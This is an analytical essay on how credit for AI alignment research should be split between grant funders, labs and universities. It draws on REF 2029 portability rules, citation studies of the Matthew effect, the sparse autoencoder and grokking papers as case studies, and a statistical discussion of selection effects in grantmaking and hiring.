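In December 2025, after a pause in the development of the rules, the REF team announced an exception for books and other long projects. Under the wording in force in January 2026, a university can submit a long work published before it hired the author, as long as the job began within five years of publication. The exception was meant to stop universities from withdrawing support for research that takes a long time. Some critics still thought it a muddle, Times Higher Education reported in *‘Half in, half out’ approach to REF 2029 outputs ‘not enough’* (2025).

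Arts and humanities associations were also still raising the objection about careers in spring 2026, according to MeCCSA's *Notes arising from UoA33 subject association meetings March 2026* (2026). Young researchers are more attractive job candidates when the new university can submit their good papers. If it can't, it has to hire them based only on the work they might do in the future.

In *Navigating the complex landscape of portability for REF 2029*, Jonathan Piotrowski, the head of REF policy, replies that the REF assesses organisations and that researchers keep their publications and CVs whatever it decides. He argues that portability encourages universities to hire people for what they have already published, and that it disadvantages applicants who have had a career break or worked in business, where they may have had little chance to write papers. He adds that an exemption for early-career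 researchers wouldn't work because universities don't consistently record which researchers are early-career.

The reply weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that early-career researchers are safe, because Piotrowski gives no figures on hiring. Portability helps whichever candidate has the better publications, and beginners will often compete with people who have had longer to write them. The beginners most likely to benefit are those who already have a few excellent papers. Many of the independent researchers labs hire are probably in a similar position.

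### When there is no first institution

Stern wanted to protect the university that had supported the research before the author left. An independent researcher has no such university. The REF test depends on employment, so a year of full-time research on a personal grant creates no link, even though a research contract for one day a week over the same period would.

If we applied the 2029 test to the researcher who moved from a grant to a lab, and treated the lab as a university, the lab could claim C, D and E, and nobody could claim A or B. The rule would stop the lab from taking credit for work it had nothing to do with, but it would also give the funder no credit.

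The exception for long works favours the new employer even more, because it applies whether or not the author had a job at another institution when the work came out. A university could therefore submit a book that someone wrote while living on savings or a personal grant up to five years before it hired them.

According to the REF 2029 change log, an earlier draft of the rules would have required universities that had employed an author only before publication to provide evidence of their support. The suggested evidence included money for research materials, presentations of work in progress, and an external grant for the research programme. The REF team dropped this requirement in December 2025 to simplify the rules. A funder has no claim under a test based on employment, but it would have a decent one under a test based on support, because it could easily show that it had paid for a year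 of someone's time.

Allowing both the lab and the funder to claim a paper doesn't help if only one of them does. Universities work hard on their REF submissions because they want the money, but the Long-Term Future Fund's part-time managers struggled to keep up even with payout reports. If a lab lists its employees' research and the funder doesn't list its grantees', a reader will credit all five papers to the lab, just as under the current-employer rule.

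Stern's worry about investment also applies to funders of independent research. A fund that loses credit whenever a lab hires one of its grantees has less reason to support promising beginners. The worry about salaries applies less to AI labs. A British university could receive public funding for a new employee's old papers, but an AI lab has no comparable reason to pay for a list of past publications.

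### What a new title does for old papers

Evaluators can't control how readers react to a researcher's new job, even if they can choose how to count papers. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that well-known scientists receive more recognition than unknown ones for work of the same quality. He called this the Matthew effect, a name people also use for the way one grant can help a scientist win the next.

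The effect is difficult to measure because well-known scientists may write better papers. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew*, largely avoided this problem by studying what happened to papers already in print when their authors became more prestigious. They studied biomedical scientists in the US whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed as investigators. Appointees stay at their universities but receive large research budgets and can add the institute's name to their affiliation. The money can't improve papers they have already published, though it might improve later ones.

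In the 2012 working paper version, Azoulay and colleagues describe how they made the comparison:

1. They took 424 scientists appointed between 1984 and 2003 and collected 7,469 papers that these scientists had published before their appointments.
2. They collected papers by 2,375 other scientists who had won respected early-career prizes in the same fields.
3. For each investigator's paper, they looked for papers by the comparison group from the same journal and year. These also had to have a similar number of authors, with the scientist in the same position on the author list (first, middle or last).
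4. From these, they chose the paper whose yearly citations had been closest to those of the investigator's paper up to the year before the appointment.
5. They measured how far the two papers' citations diverged over the following ten years, leaving out citations by the papers' own authors.

They found a match for 3,636 papers, just under half. Before the appointments, citations of the two papers in a pair followed nearly the same path on average. Afterwards, citations of the investigators' papers rose slightly for about a year and then gradually fell back.

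Almost all of the gain went to recent work. Papers published two or more years before the appointment showed no clear boost. Those from the year before it received about three extra citations in the first year and 24 over ten years. The comparison papers received 68 citations on average, so the appointment raised citations by about a third. That would move a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile, which Azoulay and colleagues considered fairly small but meaningful.

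They then looked more closely at 549 pairs of these recent papers. The appointment added 1.9 citations a year on average, but the gain was larger when readers had less information for judging a paper.

| What differed | Extra citations a year, harder to judge | Extra citations a year, easier to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Journal | 2.6 in less prestigious journals | 1.3 in more prestigious journals |
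| Topic | 2.3 for newer topics | 0.8 for older topics |
| Earlier work it built on | 3.5 if more came from other fields | 0.9 if more came from its own field |
| Author's past citations | 2.9 for less-cited authors | 0.3 for more-cited authors |

Younger investigators also gained more than older ones. Azoulay told MIT News that the appointment doesn't add much to a paper in *Cell*, *Nature* or *Science*, presumably because readers already take the journal's name as a sign that the work is good.

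The estimate for recent papers may be somewhat too high. A paper that came out a few months before the appointment has hardly any citation history, so matching is least reliable for these papers, which also show the largest boost. The institute's selection committee might have noticed that a new paper was unusually good and appointed its author partly for that reason. In that case, the paper would have collected more citations than its match even without the appointment.

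Azoulay and colleagues addressed part of this concern by separately counting citations from existing Howard Hughes investigators and from members of the National Academy of Sciences, since committee members came mostly from the Academy. These made up only about 0.2 of the 1.9 extra citations a year, so the boost didn't come mainly from committee members citing papers they had read during the selection. But other scientists could still have cited the papers because those papers were better.

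Azoulay and colleagues also describe a study that comes closer to isolating the effect of a name. Timothy Simcoe and David Waguespack looked at proposals for internet standards, where "et al." sometimes hid an author's name more or less at random. Hiding a prominent name reduced the chance that people would download the proposal, compared with hiding a less prominent name. Hiding a name didn't change the proposal itself, so quality can't easily explain the difference.

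### Could the same happen to forum posts?

Nobody has run a comparable study of independent alignment researchers who joined labs. It seems plausible that a lab job would have a larger effect on their earlier work than the Howard Hughes appointment had on biomedical papers, because Azoulay and colleagues found the largest gains under conditions that fit a newcomer's forum post. Readers can't judge such a post by the reputation of a journal. It is often about a new topic and may combine ideas from several fields. Few readers will have heard of the author, whereas the scientists in the study were already prominent before their appointments. If a lab hires the author within a year, the post is also recent.

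But this is an inference from a different field, and there are reasons to doubt it. Forum readers can see votes and comments, which give them some idea of a post's quality before they know where the author works. If the post includes code, they can also check the result. And a lab job is less public than a major scientific honour, so many readers may never hear about it.

If the effect does carry over, it makes grants look better, while the current-employer rule makes them look worse. Suppose two grantees write equally good papers, both on course for 68 citations, and a lab hires only one of them. With a boost as large as the one in the study, the hired grantee's paper would end up with 92. An evaluator who credits papers by where they were written would credit the grant with all 92, although 24 of them came from the author's new job. An evaluator who uses the current-employer rule would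 credit the whole paper to the lab. Both would probably also conclude that the lab had hired the stronger researcher, even though the two papers were equally good.

The simplest way to avoid this is to count only the citations a paper received before the lab hired its author. But that leaves few citations to count for recent papers, which are the most likely to get a boost. Evaluators could instead ask experts to assess the papers without the authors' names, although in a field this small the experts might recognise some of the work.

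## Two lines of research followed from grant to lab

Two real careers left enough of a public record to follow. Hoagy Cunningham worked on a stipend and in a fellowship programme, helped write a well-known interpretability paper, and later joined Anthropic. Neel Nanda left Anthropic, published a well-known paper as an independent researcher, and then joined Google DeepMind.

### A problem from Anthropic

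Cunningham's paper grew out of a problem in interpretability. A neural network is built from units called neurons, and it would be easier to understand if each neuron stood for one thing, but many neurons stand for several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

In September 2022 a team at Anthropic had offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network may represent more concepts, or features, than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of possible neuron activity. The team called this superposition. It works only if few features are active at once, because otherwise they interfere with each other.

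If that is right, researchers should be able to recover the features by looking for directions instead of neurons. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried this at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and described it in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They made artificial data from features they already knew, and found that a very simple method could recover them. A sparse autoencoder works like this:

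1. Run text through a model and record the activity of one layer as a list of numbers, x.
2. Multiply x by a matrix, add a constant to each entry and replace negative values with zero. The result, c, has one number for each candidate feature.
3. Rebuild x as well as possible from c alone.
4. Adjust the matrix and the constants to make the loss small, where

loss = squared error of the rebuilt x + α × sum of the numbers in c

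The first term rewards accuracy. The second pushes most of the numbers in c to zero, so that only a few active features represent each piece of text. α sets the balance between the two terms.

Conjecture's code was proprietary. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the experiment with public code, and mentions that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had replicated it too. Bricken had also commented on the interim report, so at least one researcher who later co-wrote Anthropic's paper on the method knew about Conjecture's work early.

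### The 2023 paper

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the method to two small public language models. To check whether a person could understand the features, they gave GPT-4 text that activated a feature and had it describe the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on other text. A feature scored higher the closer these predictions were to its actual activations.

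The features scored much better than individual neurons and other decompositions in the early layers of the smaller model. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

Another experiment tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. The researchers gave a model sentences in which one person hands something to another, and tried to make it respond as if the recipient had a different name. They needed to change fewer features than with a standard statistical decomposition. But the autoencoder lost information. When they replaced one layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

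A training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so people outside a lab could afford to do this research.

### What the grants were for

According to the paper's acknowledgements, the Long-Term Future Fund supported co-author Logan Riggs, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) supported co-author Robert Huben, and the MATS fellowship "greatly helped" Cunningham. AI Safety Support, a non-profit, funded Cunningham's place in the fellowship.

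The Long-Term Future Fund had also given Cunningham an earlier stipend. Bergal and colleagues report three grants to him and Riggs in 2022. They list Riggs as Logan Smith, the name he also uses on the conference version of the paper.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Logan Smith | $40,000 | Language-model tools to help alignment researchers |
| September 2022 | Logan Smith | $40,000 | Research on how a system's values form during training |
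| October 2022 | Hoagy Cunningham | $20,000 | Preventing hidden messages in interpretable representations |

None of these descriptions mentions sparse autoencoders. The first grant came eight months before *Toy Models of Superposition*, so the fund can't have had that line of research in mind. If Cunningham's six-month stipend began on approval, it ran out around April 2023, before he did the work in *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, an earlier write-up from the summer 2023 MATS cohort. His grant may have helped him get started on the topic, but the paper doesn't credit it.

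The fund nevertheless counts the paper among its results. Zhang and colleagues describe it under a grant to Smith whose stated purpose was still language-model tools. The fund had by then supported Smith for two years at $40,000 every six months, and they add that it had also supported Cunningham. The fund didn't make a grant specifically to continue and scale up the sparse autoencoder work until the third quarter of 2023, when the paper was nearly finished.

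So the fund's stipends to Smith and Open Philanthropy's grant to Huben paid for part of the research, and Cunningham's 2022 stipend paid for preparation at most. It seems too harsh to call Smith's grants failures, though they might look that way when checked against their stated purposes, because a stipend is partly a bet on a person, and good researchers change topics. But a funder who takes credit for an unplanned success should also count the grantees who changed topics and found nothing.

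Many other organisations could claim a part in the paper.

| Organisation | Connection to the paper |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed the explanation that the method relies on, and later employed Cunningham |
| Conjecture | Paid for the interim report |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Supported Riggs, and Cunningham earlier |
| Open Philanthropy | Supported Huben |
| MATS | Cunningham's fellowship programme |
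| EleutherAI | Affiliation of Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs |
| Bristol AI Safety Centre | Ewart's second affiliation |
| Apollo Research | Sharkey's affiliation by 2023 |
| OpenAI | Gave credits for the models that scored the features |
| CoreWeave | Gave EleutherAI the computing power |

MATS lists Cunningham and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on its website as the work of its fellow, and EleutherAI has its own page for the paper. Both claims are reasonable. Under the printed-affiliation rule, though, the Long-Term Future Fund would get no credit because its grantee, Riggs, listed EleutherAI as his affiliation. Open Philanthropy would get some, but only because its grantee, Huben, listed none.

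The order of authors differs between versions of the paper. The 2023 preprint lists Cunningham first, while the published version (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) lists Huben first. Anyone who credits papers by first author would therefore credit a MATS fellow if they used the preprint and an Open Philanthropy grantee if they used the published version.

### What Anthropic added

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023, a few weeks after the preprint. Bricken and colleagues write that the outside researchers had "independently investigated" sparse autoencoders in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*. They describe their own approach as similar to that of Sharkey's group. They had first tried to build networks without superposition, but gave up when the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They also considered more sophisticated ways of finding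 features, but chose the sparse autoencoder partly because it could handle much more data.

They trained it on 8 billion recordings of a layer's activity, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues had used. They extracted up to 131,072 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Their language model had only one layer, while the outside group had studied deeper models.

If nobody outside the lab had worked on the problem in 2023, the field would probably still have had a convincing demonstration by October. The independent paper added confirmation by a second group, on different models and with public code. That is useful, especially for a new method, but it is a smaller contribution than the paper's fame might suggest. There is a stronger case that Conjecture's interim report influenced what Anthropic did, and a company, not a grant, paid for that report.

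Anthropic then applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on it, the largest with about 34 million features. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code, and lying. The results were still rough, since about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, the short pieces into which a model splits text.

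Cunningham is one of the paper's 26 authors. This confirms, at least in his case, the fund manager's belief that Anthropic had hired former grantees who worked on sparse autoencoders. Callum McDougall, another author, shared a $125,000 grant from the fund in 2022 to study modularity in neural networks.

An independent researcher could not have done this project, because Claude 3 Sonnet's internals are private and the experiments needed far more computing power. The lab's contribution is clear, but Cunningham's is harder to judge. An author list doesn't show whether the project would have gone differently without him, and Anthropic had a large team working on the method before his name appeared on its papers.

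### From Anthropic to independent work

Nanda, by contrast, had already worked at a lab, Anthropic, before he began independent research. He worked there under Chris Olah, who led much of the early research on interpreting neural networks, and helped write two of the team's papers. In *Interlude*, a short blog post, he says that he had left a few months earlier, taken some time off and begun "poking around at some independent research". The post announced his first results, which he and Tom Lieberum wrote up in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* and posted on 15 August (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022).

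Some small networks show grokking, in which they memorise their training examples quickly but get new ones wrong for a long time, then abruptly start getting them right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network learning to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 20 makes 7. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those, but needed about 10,000 passes through the data before it could add the rest correctly.

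They worked out the algorithm it had learned. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets how far each step moves around the circle. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Wrong answers can come close at one value of w, so the network adds up the scores from five different values, and only the right answer does well on all of them.

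To test this explanation, they removed parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five components made its answers much worse, while removing everything else improved them.

Knowing the final algorithm let them look for it earlier in training. They removed the five components at each stage and measured how much this hurt performance on the memorised examples. The damage grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new examples was still poor. The network was already building the general solution during this period, and its performance on new examples improved suddenly when it shed the memorised answers.

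### Who could claim the grokking paper

Nanda, Lieberum and Jess Smith appear on the paper as independent researchers, and Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt were at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the statement of contributions, Nanda did most of the research, Lieberum first noticed the repeating patterns inside the network, and Steinhardt suggested presenting the results as measures of progress. Nanda later said that Chan did almost all the work of getting the paper into academic form. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, lists the paper as an oral presentation. Chan's and Steinhardt's work gives Berkeley a real claim to some of the credit.

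It is less clear whether the grant paid for this discovery. Open Philanthropy gave Nanda $70,000 for "independent research on interpretability", but its public description includes no date or project, and the paper's acknowledgements mention no grant. If the money arrived before the summer of 2022, it may have paid for the whole project. If it came after the August post, it can only have supported the later version and whatever Nanda did next, and the first results would have been a reason for the grant.

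Anthropic's part is easier to establish. Nanda thanks its interpretability team, especially Olah, for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened". Acknowledgements tend to be generous, but Nanda also writes that the paper draws heavily on techniques from the two Anthropic papers he had helped write. Much of what made the project possible predated any grant for independent work.

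Anthropic gets no credit for this under any of the four attribution rules. It isn't on the paper, the research didn't happen there, and Nanda doesn't work there now. Google DeepMind does get credit under the current-employer rule, although it had nothing to do with the research. Nanda was still independent when he recorded his interview for the podcast AXRP, and the host says in the introduction that he was about to join DeepMind. The paper was already public by then.

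The case is therefore poor evidence that a grant can turn a newcomer into a strong researcher, but better evidence that someone with lab training can do good work outside a lab. To repeat the success, a funder would need to find more people like Nanda as they leave a lab, and there may not be many.

Nanda has since supported other independent researchers. In July 2023 Arthur Conmy received $52,000 to work with him for six months, according to the grant page *Arthur Conmy*, and their collaboration soon produced a paper. Nanda now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and makes small grants through Manifund, including $19,200 for a MATS project. If one of these grantees does important work, DeepMind will have helped to train that researcher, even if it never employs them.

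### Later judgements of the same work

Judgments of this work's value depend on when they were made. In the spring of 2024, sparse autoencoders looked like a major success. Zhang posted the fund's report on LessWrong as *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, and there he called the grantees' work "quite similar" to Anthropic's, which had caused a lot of excitement. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, calls sparse autoencoders the most successful method of their kind so far in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*.

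*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) added to doubts about the method. It reports that the usual measures of quality were broadly similar for trained networks and for networks with random weights, which had never learned anything. A good score therefore can't show by itself that an autoencoder has found concepts the network learned. This weakens the evidence from the scores that Cunningham and colleagues reported. It weakens the evidence from their experiment with names less, because that experiment measured effects on a trained model's behaviour.

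In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after simpler methods did better at detecting harmful requests.

Researchers are still working on the method. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes it as scalable, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) is one of many attempts to improve it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites applications from removing a model's knowledge of a subject to improving search, along with work on the method's theoretical limits. Some critics are harsher. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford researcher's commentary on a diss song about interpretability, one of the song's two targets is sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

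An evaluator looking at the grants to Smith and Cunningham in January 2023 would have found no paper on sparse autoencoders. The same grants would have looked brilliant in June 2024 and might have looked only good a year later, though the research they paid for was the same on all three dates. Evaluators should therefore date their verdict on a grant and preferably review it some years later.

Such changes matter more for some comparisons than others. If sparse autoencoders turn out to be less useful than people hoped, Anthropic's papers on them lose value along with the independent one, so the comparison between independent researchers and lab employees on that topic hardly changes. But the result could reverse a comparison between a grantee who worked on sparse autoencoders and one who worked on mathematical theory, and it could change a funder's view of whether the money was well spent.

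Nanda's opinion of his own paper has also shifted. When a reader called the 2022 post some of the most significant alignment work in years, he replied that he wouldn't count it among the significant work. In a later review posted under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, he was proud of it, mainly as proof that people can reverse-engineer a trained network, but said that others often overrated it and cared too much about the particular algorithm. He thought much of its value came from drawing people into the field, and that the attention it got on Twitter did more for that than the conference did.

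The result has held up well, within limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, says that grokking is where researchers have demonstrated such progress measures "most completely". But they usually derive these measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues had already pointed out that their measures couldn't predict when a sudden improvement would come.

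### Why two successes give no success rate

Both cases are in this section because the research became famous and the researchers joined labs. They are useful for studying how credit moves, but not for estimating how often grants for independent work succeed. The report that lists Cunningham's stipend covers 327 grants. The careers of Cunningham, Smith and McDougall are consistent with a success rate of about 1%, if the four grants that supported them were the only successes, and equally consistent with a rate of about 50%, if half of the other grants also went well.

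The same list includes $43,600 in June 2022 for independent interpretability research and $48,000 that September for a MATS fellow to continue working on alignment and interpretability. Both would be natural comparisons for Smith's and Cunningham's grants, but the recipients are anonymous.

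## Strong researchers selected into grants and jobs

Even with complete records of every applicant, we couldn't measure what grants achieve by comparing recipients with rejected applicants. Funders try to pick the best applicants, so the people they choose would probably do better than the people they turn down even if nobody received any money.

### Splitting the gap in two

To keep the notation simple, suppose that no applicant has a job offer from a lab. Everyone the funder accepts then produces Y(grant), and everyone it rejects produces Y(neither). An outsider with complete records could work out this difference:

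observed gap = average Y(grant) of the funded − average Y(neither) of the unfunded

Now subtract the average Y(neither) of the funded people, which is what they would have produced without their grants, and add it back again. The total stays the same, but it now has two parts:

grant effect = average Y(grant) of the funded − average Y(neither) of the funded

selection effect = average Y(neither) of the funded − average Y(neither) of the unfunded

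observed gap = grant effect + selection effect

Suppose funded people average 10 and unfunded people average 3, a gap of 7. If the funded people would have averaged 8 without their grants, the grant effect is 2 and the selection effect is 5. If they would have averaged 4, the grant effect is 6 and the selection effect is 1, but the records would look the same.

The selection effect can also be negative. Coefficient Giving has a policy of sometimes turning down good applicants who have equivalent support elsewhere, and those applicants may go on to do very well. If enough of them did, the gap between funded and rejected applicants would make the grants look less useful than they were.

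### How large selection could be

Suppose a funder scores its applicants and funds the top 30%, the share the Long-Term Future Fund accepted in the year to March 2023 according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. Suppose also that the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the applicants' later ability, where 0 would mean the scores were useless and 1 that they were perfect. If scores and ability both follow a bell curve, we can calculate the selection effect in standard deviations (about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average).

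1. The line between the top 30% and everyone else is 0.52 standard deviations above the average score.
2. The people above that line have an average score of 1.16.
3. With a correlation of 0.5, half of their lead in scores carries over to ability, so they are 0.58 above the average applicant in ability.
4. The other 70% have to balance this out, so they are 0.25 below the average.

The funded people are therefore 0.83 standard deviations ahead before the grants have any effect. If the grants then improved their work by 0.2 standard deviations, the observed gap would be 1.03, and selection would account for about 80% of it.

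The gap shrinks as the scores get noisier.

| Correlation between score and later ability | Funded | Rejected | Gap with no grant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.81 | −0.35 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | +0.58 | −0.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | +0.35 | −0.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | +0.12 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap from selection depends much less on the share of applicants funded than on how well the funder can judge them. At the fund's 2020 rate of 16%, a correlation of 0.5 would produce a gap of about 0.9, only slightly more than at 30%. If a funder chose at random, there would be no selection effect, and the observed gap would measure the grant effect directly. The better a funder is at judging applicants, the less a simple comparison reveals about the effect of its grants. This is why the study of NIH applicants looked only at people who scored close to the funding line.

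A funder can misjudge many applicants even when the gap between the averages is large. With a correlation of 0.5, the funder in this example would reject about a third of the strongest tenth of its applicants.

### What alignment funders look for

Nobody has published the correlation between an alignment funder's scores and what applicants later did, but there is some evidence about how these funders choose. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to have done significantly better. He thought this suggested a model in which people first show they can do the work by doing it for free, and are paid for it later. He said the model has tradeoffs but didn't list them. One is surely that it favours people who can afford to work for free.

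Sempere gave no numbers for this and could judge only 17 grants, so it's more an impression than a measurement. It is plausible, though, and it matters for both parts of the gap. If funders prefer people with relevant experience, and those people tend to do better, the selection effect is larger. The grant effect may also be smaller, because someone who was already doing the research unpaid might well have continued without the grant. For example, John Wentworth's existing reputation made his 2021 grant very likely to produce good research, but it also makes it harder to argue that the research depended on the grant.

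Funders also choose people they have heard of. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, described this in an August 2023 comment on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. She wrote that the managers deferred to other people's impressions of applicants, so known applicants were "much more likely to be funded". The fund found it easy to support people from the effective altruism and rationalist communities but was much less likely to notice promising people outside them. Kagan thought this was common in similar organisations but particularly severe at the fund because the managers had so little time.

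Kagan gave no acceptance rates for known and unknown applicants, but she had seen the process from the inside, and her comment about it was unflattering. Being known can indicate ability, since somebody has usually seen the person's work. It also brings advantages that have little to do with ability, such as friends who read drafts and hear about jobs. These advantages would have helped the grantees even without the money, so they are part of the selection effect too.

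The same networks can hurt applicants the fund rejected. Kagan said the fund was also inclined to lean on Open Philanthropy's evaluations. If two funders rely on the same opinions, an applicant rejected by one is less likely to get money from the other, and their Y(neither) will be lower than if the funders had judged independently. Kagan suggested that the fund hire managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. The Transformative AI Fund has full-time staff, but it is too new to know whether it will choose differently.

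### Sixty guesses about junior researchers

If nobody can tell which newcomers will become good researchers, the selection effect should be small. Lawrence Chan, who helped write the grokking paper, argues in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) that people in the field take rejections too seriously, given how unreliable these judgements are. Applications contain little information, and reviewers don't spend long on them. Chan says first-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI PhD programme are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. Research taste and motivation are hard to judge on paper, and the grades and publication counts that reviewers can easily see predict research success rather weakly.

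The post's best evidence comes from a senior AI safety researcher, who sent it to Chan anonymously. The researcher listed people they had met before 2021, when those people were junior or new to the field, and rated each one twice on a ten-point scale. The first rating was a guess at how promising the person had seemed at the time, and the second was how promising the person seemed now, often after some Googling. Sixty of the people had been junior but already motivated by AI safety when the researcher met them.

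On average, the second rating was 0.05 higher than the first, so the researcher had been neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large given that most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now seemed most promising had first struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

We can use these figures to check whether a correlation of 0.5 is reasonable. If both sets of ratings had the same standard deviation, s, and the correlation between them was r, then

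(standard deviation of the changes)² = 2 × s² × (1 − r)

The post doesn't give s. If s was 1.37, r would be 0.5, as in the worked example. If s was 1.2, r would be about 0.35, and at 1.0 it would be about 0.06. All three values of s are consistent with most ratings being between 5 and 8. For a funder who judged people this well and accepted 30% of them, the selection effect could then be anywhere from 0.83 down to about 0.1.

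The true correlation may have been even lower, because the researcher was recalling first impressions after learning how people had turned out, and such memories tend to drift towards what we now believe. The researcher warned against taking the numbers too seriously for this reason. But a funder usually knows more than someone can learn from one meeting, because it has a written proposal, references and often some past work. So I expect a careful funder to do better than the researcher did, though probably not much better than a correlation of 0.5 for people who are new to the field.

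Beth Barnes, who then ran an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told Chan that she had felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even those that followed long work trials. She cared mostly about how fast people would improve, which is harder to assess than their current ability. Their performance also seemed to depend heavily on things like how much attention she had given them.

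A commenter on Chan's post pointed out another source of noise. Many AI safety researchers think some of their colleagues' work is close to useless, so they can easily confuse their opinion of a newcomer with their opinion of the newcomer's topic. This should weaken the link between a funder's scores and ability. But if people with the same tastes later judge the results, they will also tend to prefer the funded work, and the gap will look larger than it is.

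### Labs choose from the people funders chose

When a lab hires former grantees, it selects from people whom funders have already selected. The lab can look at a year or more of their research, which is better evidence than an application, but the results partly reflect luck. A researcher may pick a problem that turns out to be easy, or finish a paper just as its topic becomes popular.

People with the best records have usually been luckier than average, and that luck may not repeat, so their later results tend to fall back towards the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The senior researcher's ratings show the same pattern, since people with the highest first ratings mostly stayed level or slipped a little, while those with low ones tended to rise.

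A simple formula estimates how much of a good record will last:

expected usual output = group average + reliability × (record − group average)

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's records that comes from lasting differences between them. The rest is luck.

In the invented cohort of 100 grantees, the 20 whom labs later hired produced research worth 10 on average, compared with 3.2 for the whole cohort. If the reliability is 0.5 and the labs chose people only by these records, the hires' usual output is 3.2 + 0.5 × 6.8, or 6.6.

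If they move to a lab that has no effect on their work, their average falls from 10 to 6.6, and the lab seems to have made them worse. If the lab instead adds 3.4 to each person's output, their average stays at 10, and the lab seems to have had no effect.

The research worth 10 still exists, so it should count toward what the grantees produced. It is misleading only as a guide to what the same people would do in another year or job. The overstatement is smaller if labs rely on interviews and tests as well as past research, because a lucky paper won't help much with those.

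### AI researchers who left universities for companies

Nobody has measured this selection effect for independent alignment researchers, but several studies have followed AI researchers who moved from universities to industry. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) examined the publications of 60,701 AI researchers. The 4,751 who moved from academia to industry had more papers and citations on average than any other group.

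Those averages may include papers from after the move, so they don't prove that companies picked the strongest people. In a separate, more convincing analysis of who moved, researchers with more citations beforehand were more likely to leave for industry, while those with more papers were less likely to. Companies seem to have wanted people whose work had attracted attention, which depends more on luck than the number of papers does.

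Jurowetzki and colleagues then compared movers with similar researchers who had stayed. After the move, the movers' citation rank was about 5% higher, but it fell by about 0.7% a year, and the advantage was gone within roughly a decade. Matching removes some of the effect of luck, because stayers with equally good records had probably been about equally lucky. But it can't account for differences that a company noticed in an interview and that the publication data never showed.

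Regression to the mean wouldn't produce an early rise, so something else must have outweighed it, and the employer is an obvious candidate. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* that papers by all-industry teams were more likely to be highly cited, even after accounting for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige. A mover's citations could therefore rise because of the company's resources or name. The study also found that academic teams tended to produce more novel work.

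Employers can matter a great deal in other sciences too. In *Where Discovery Happens*, Chandra and Xu (2025) compared the same life scientists before and after they changed institutions, and attributed 50 to 60% of a scientist's research output to the institution. An employer effect that large could easily hide regression to the mean.

Newer evidence is less favourable to the movers' later work. Jurowetzki and other colleagues report in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, and that their research tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, cites a 2025 paper, apparently the same one, as finding that top-cited researchers about five years into their careers were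 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than researchers with average citations who were ten years in. This figure combines the effects of youth and citations, so it overstates how strongly companies select on either.

We would expect researchers' influence to fall after they join a company if companies hire people after an unusually good run. But it could also fall because companies keep their employees' best work private, and the newest study suggests that this explains a large part of the fall.

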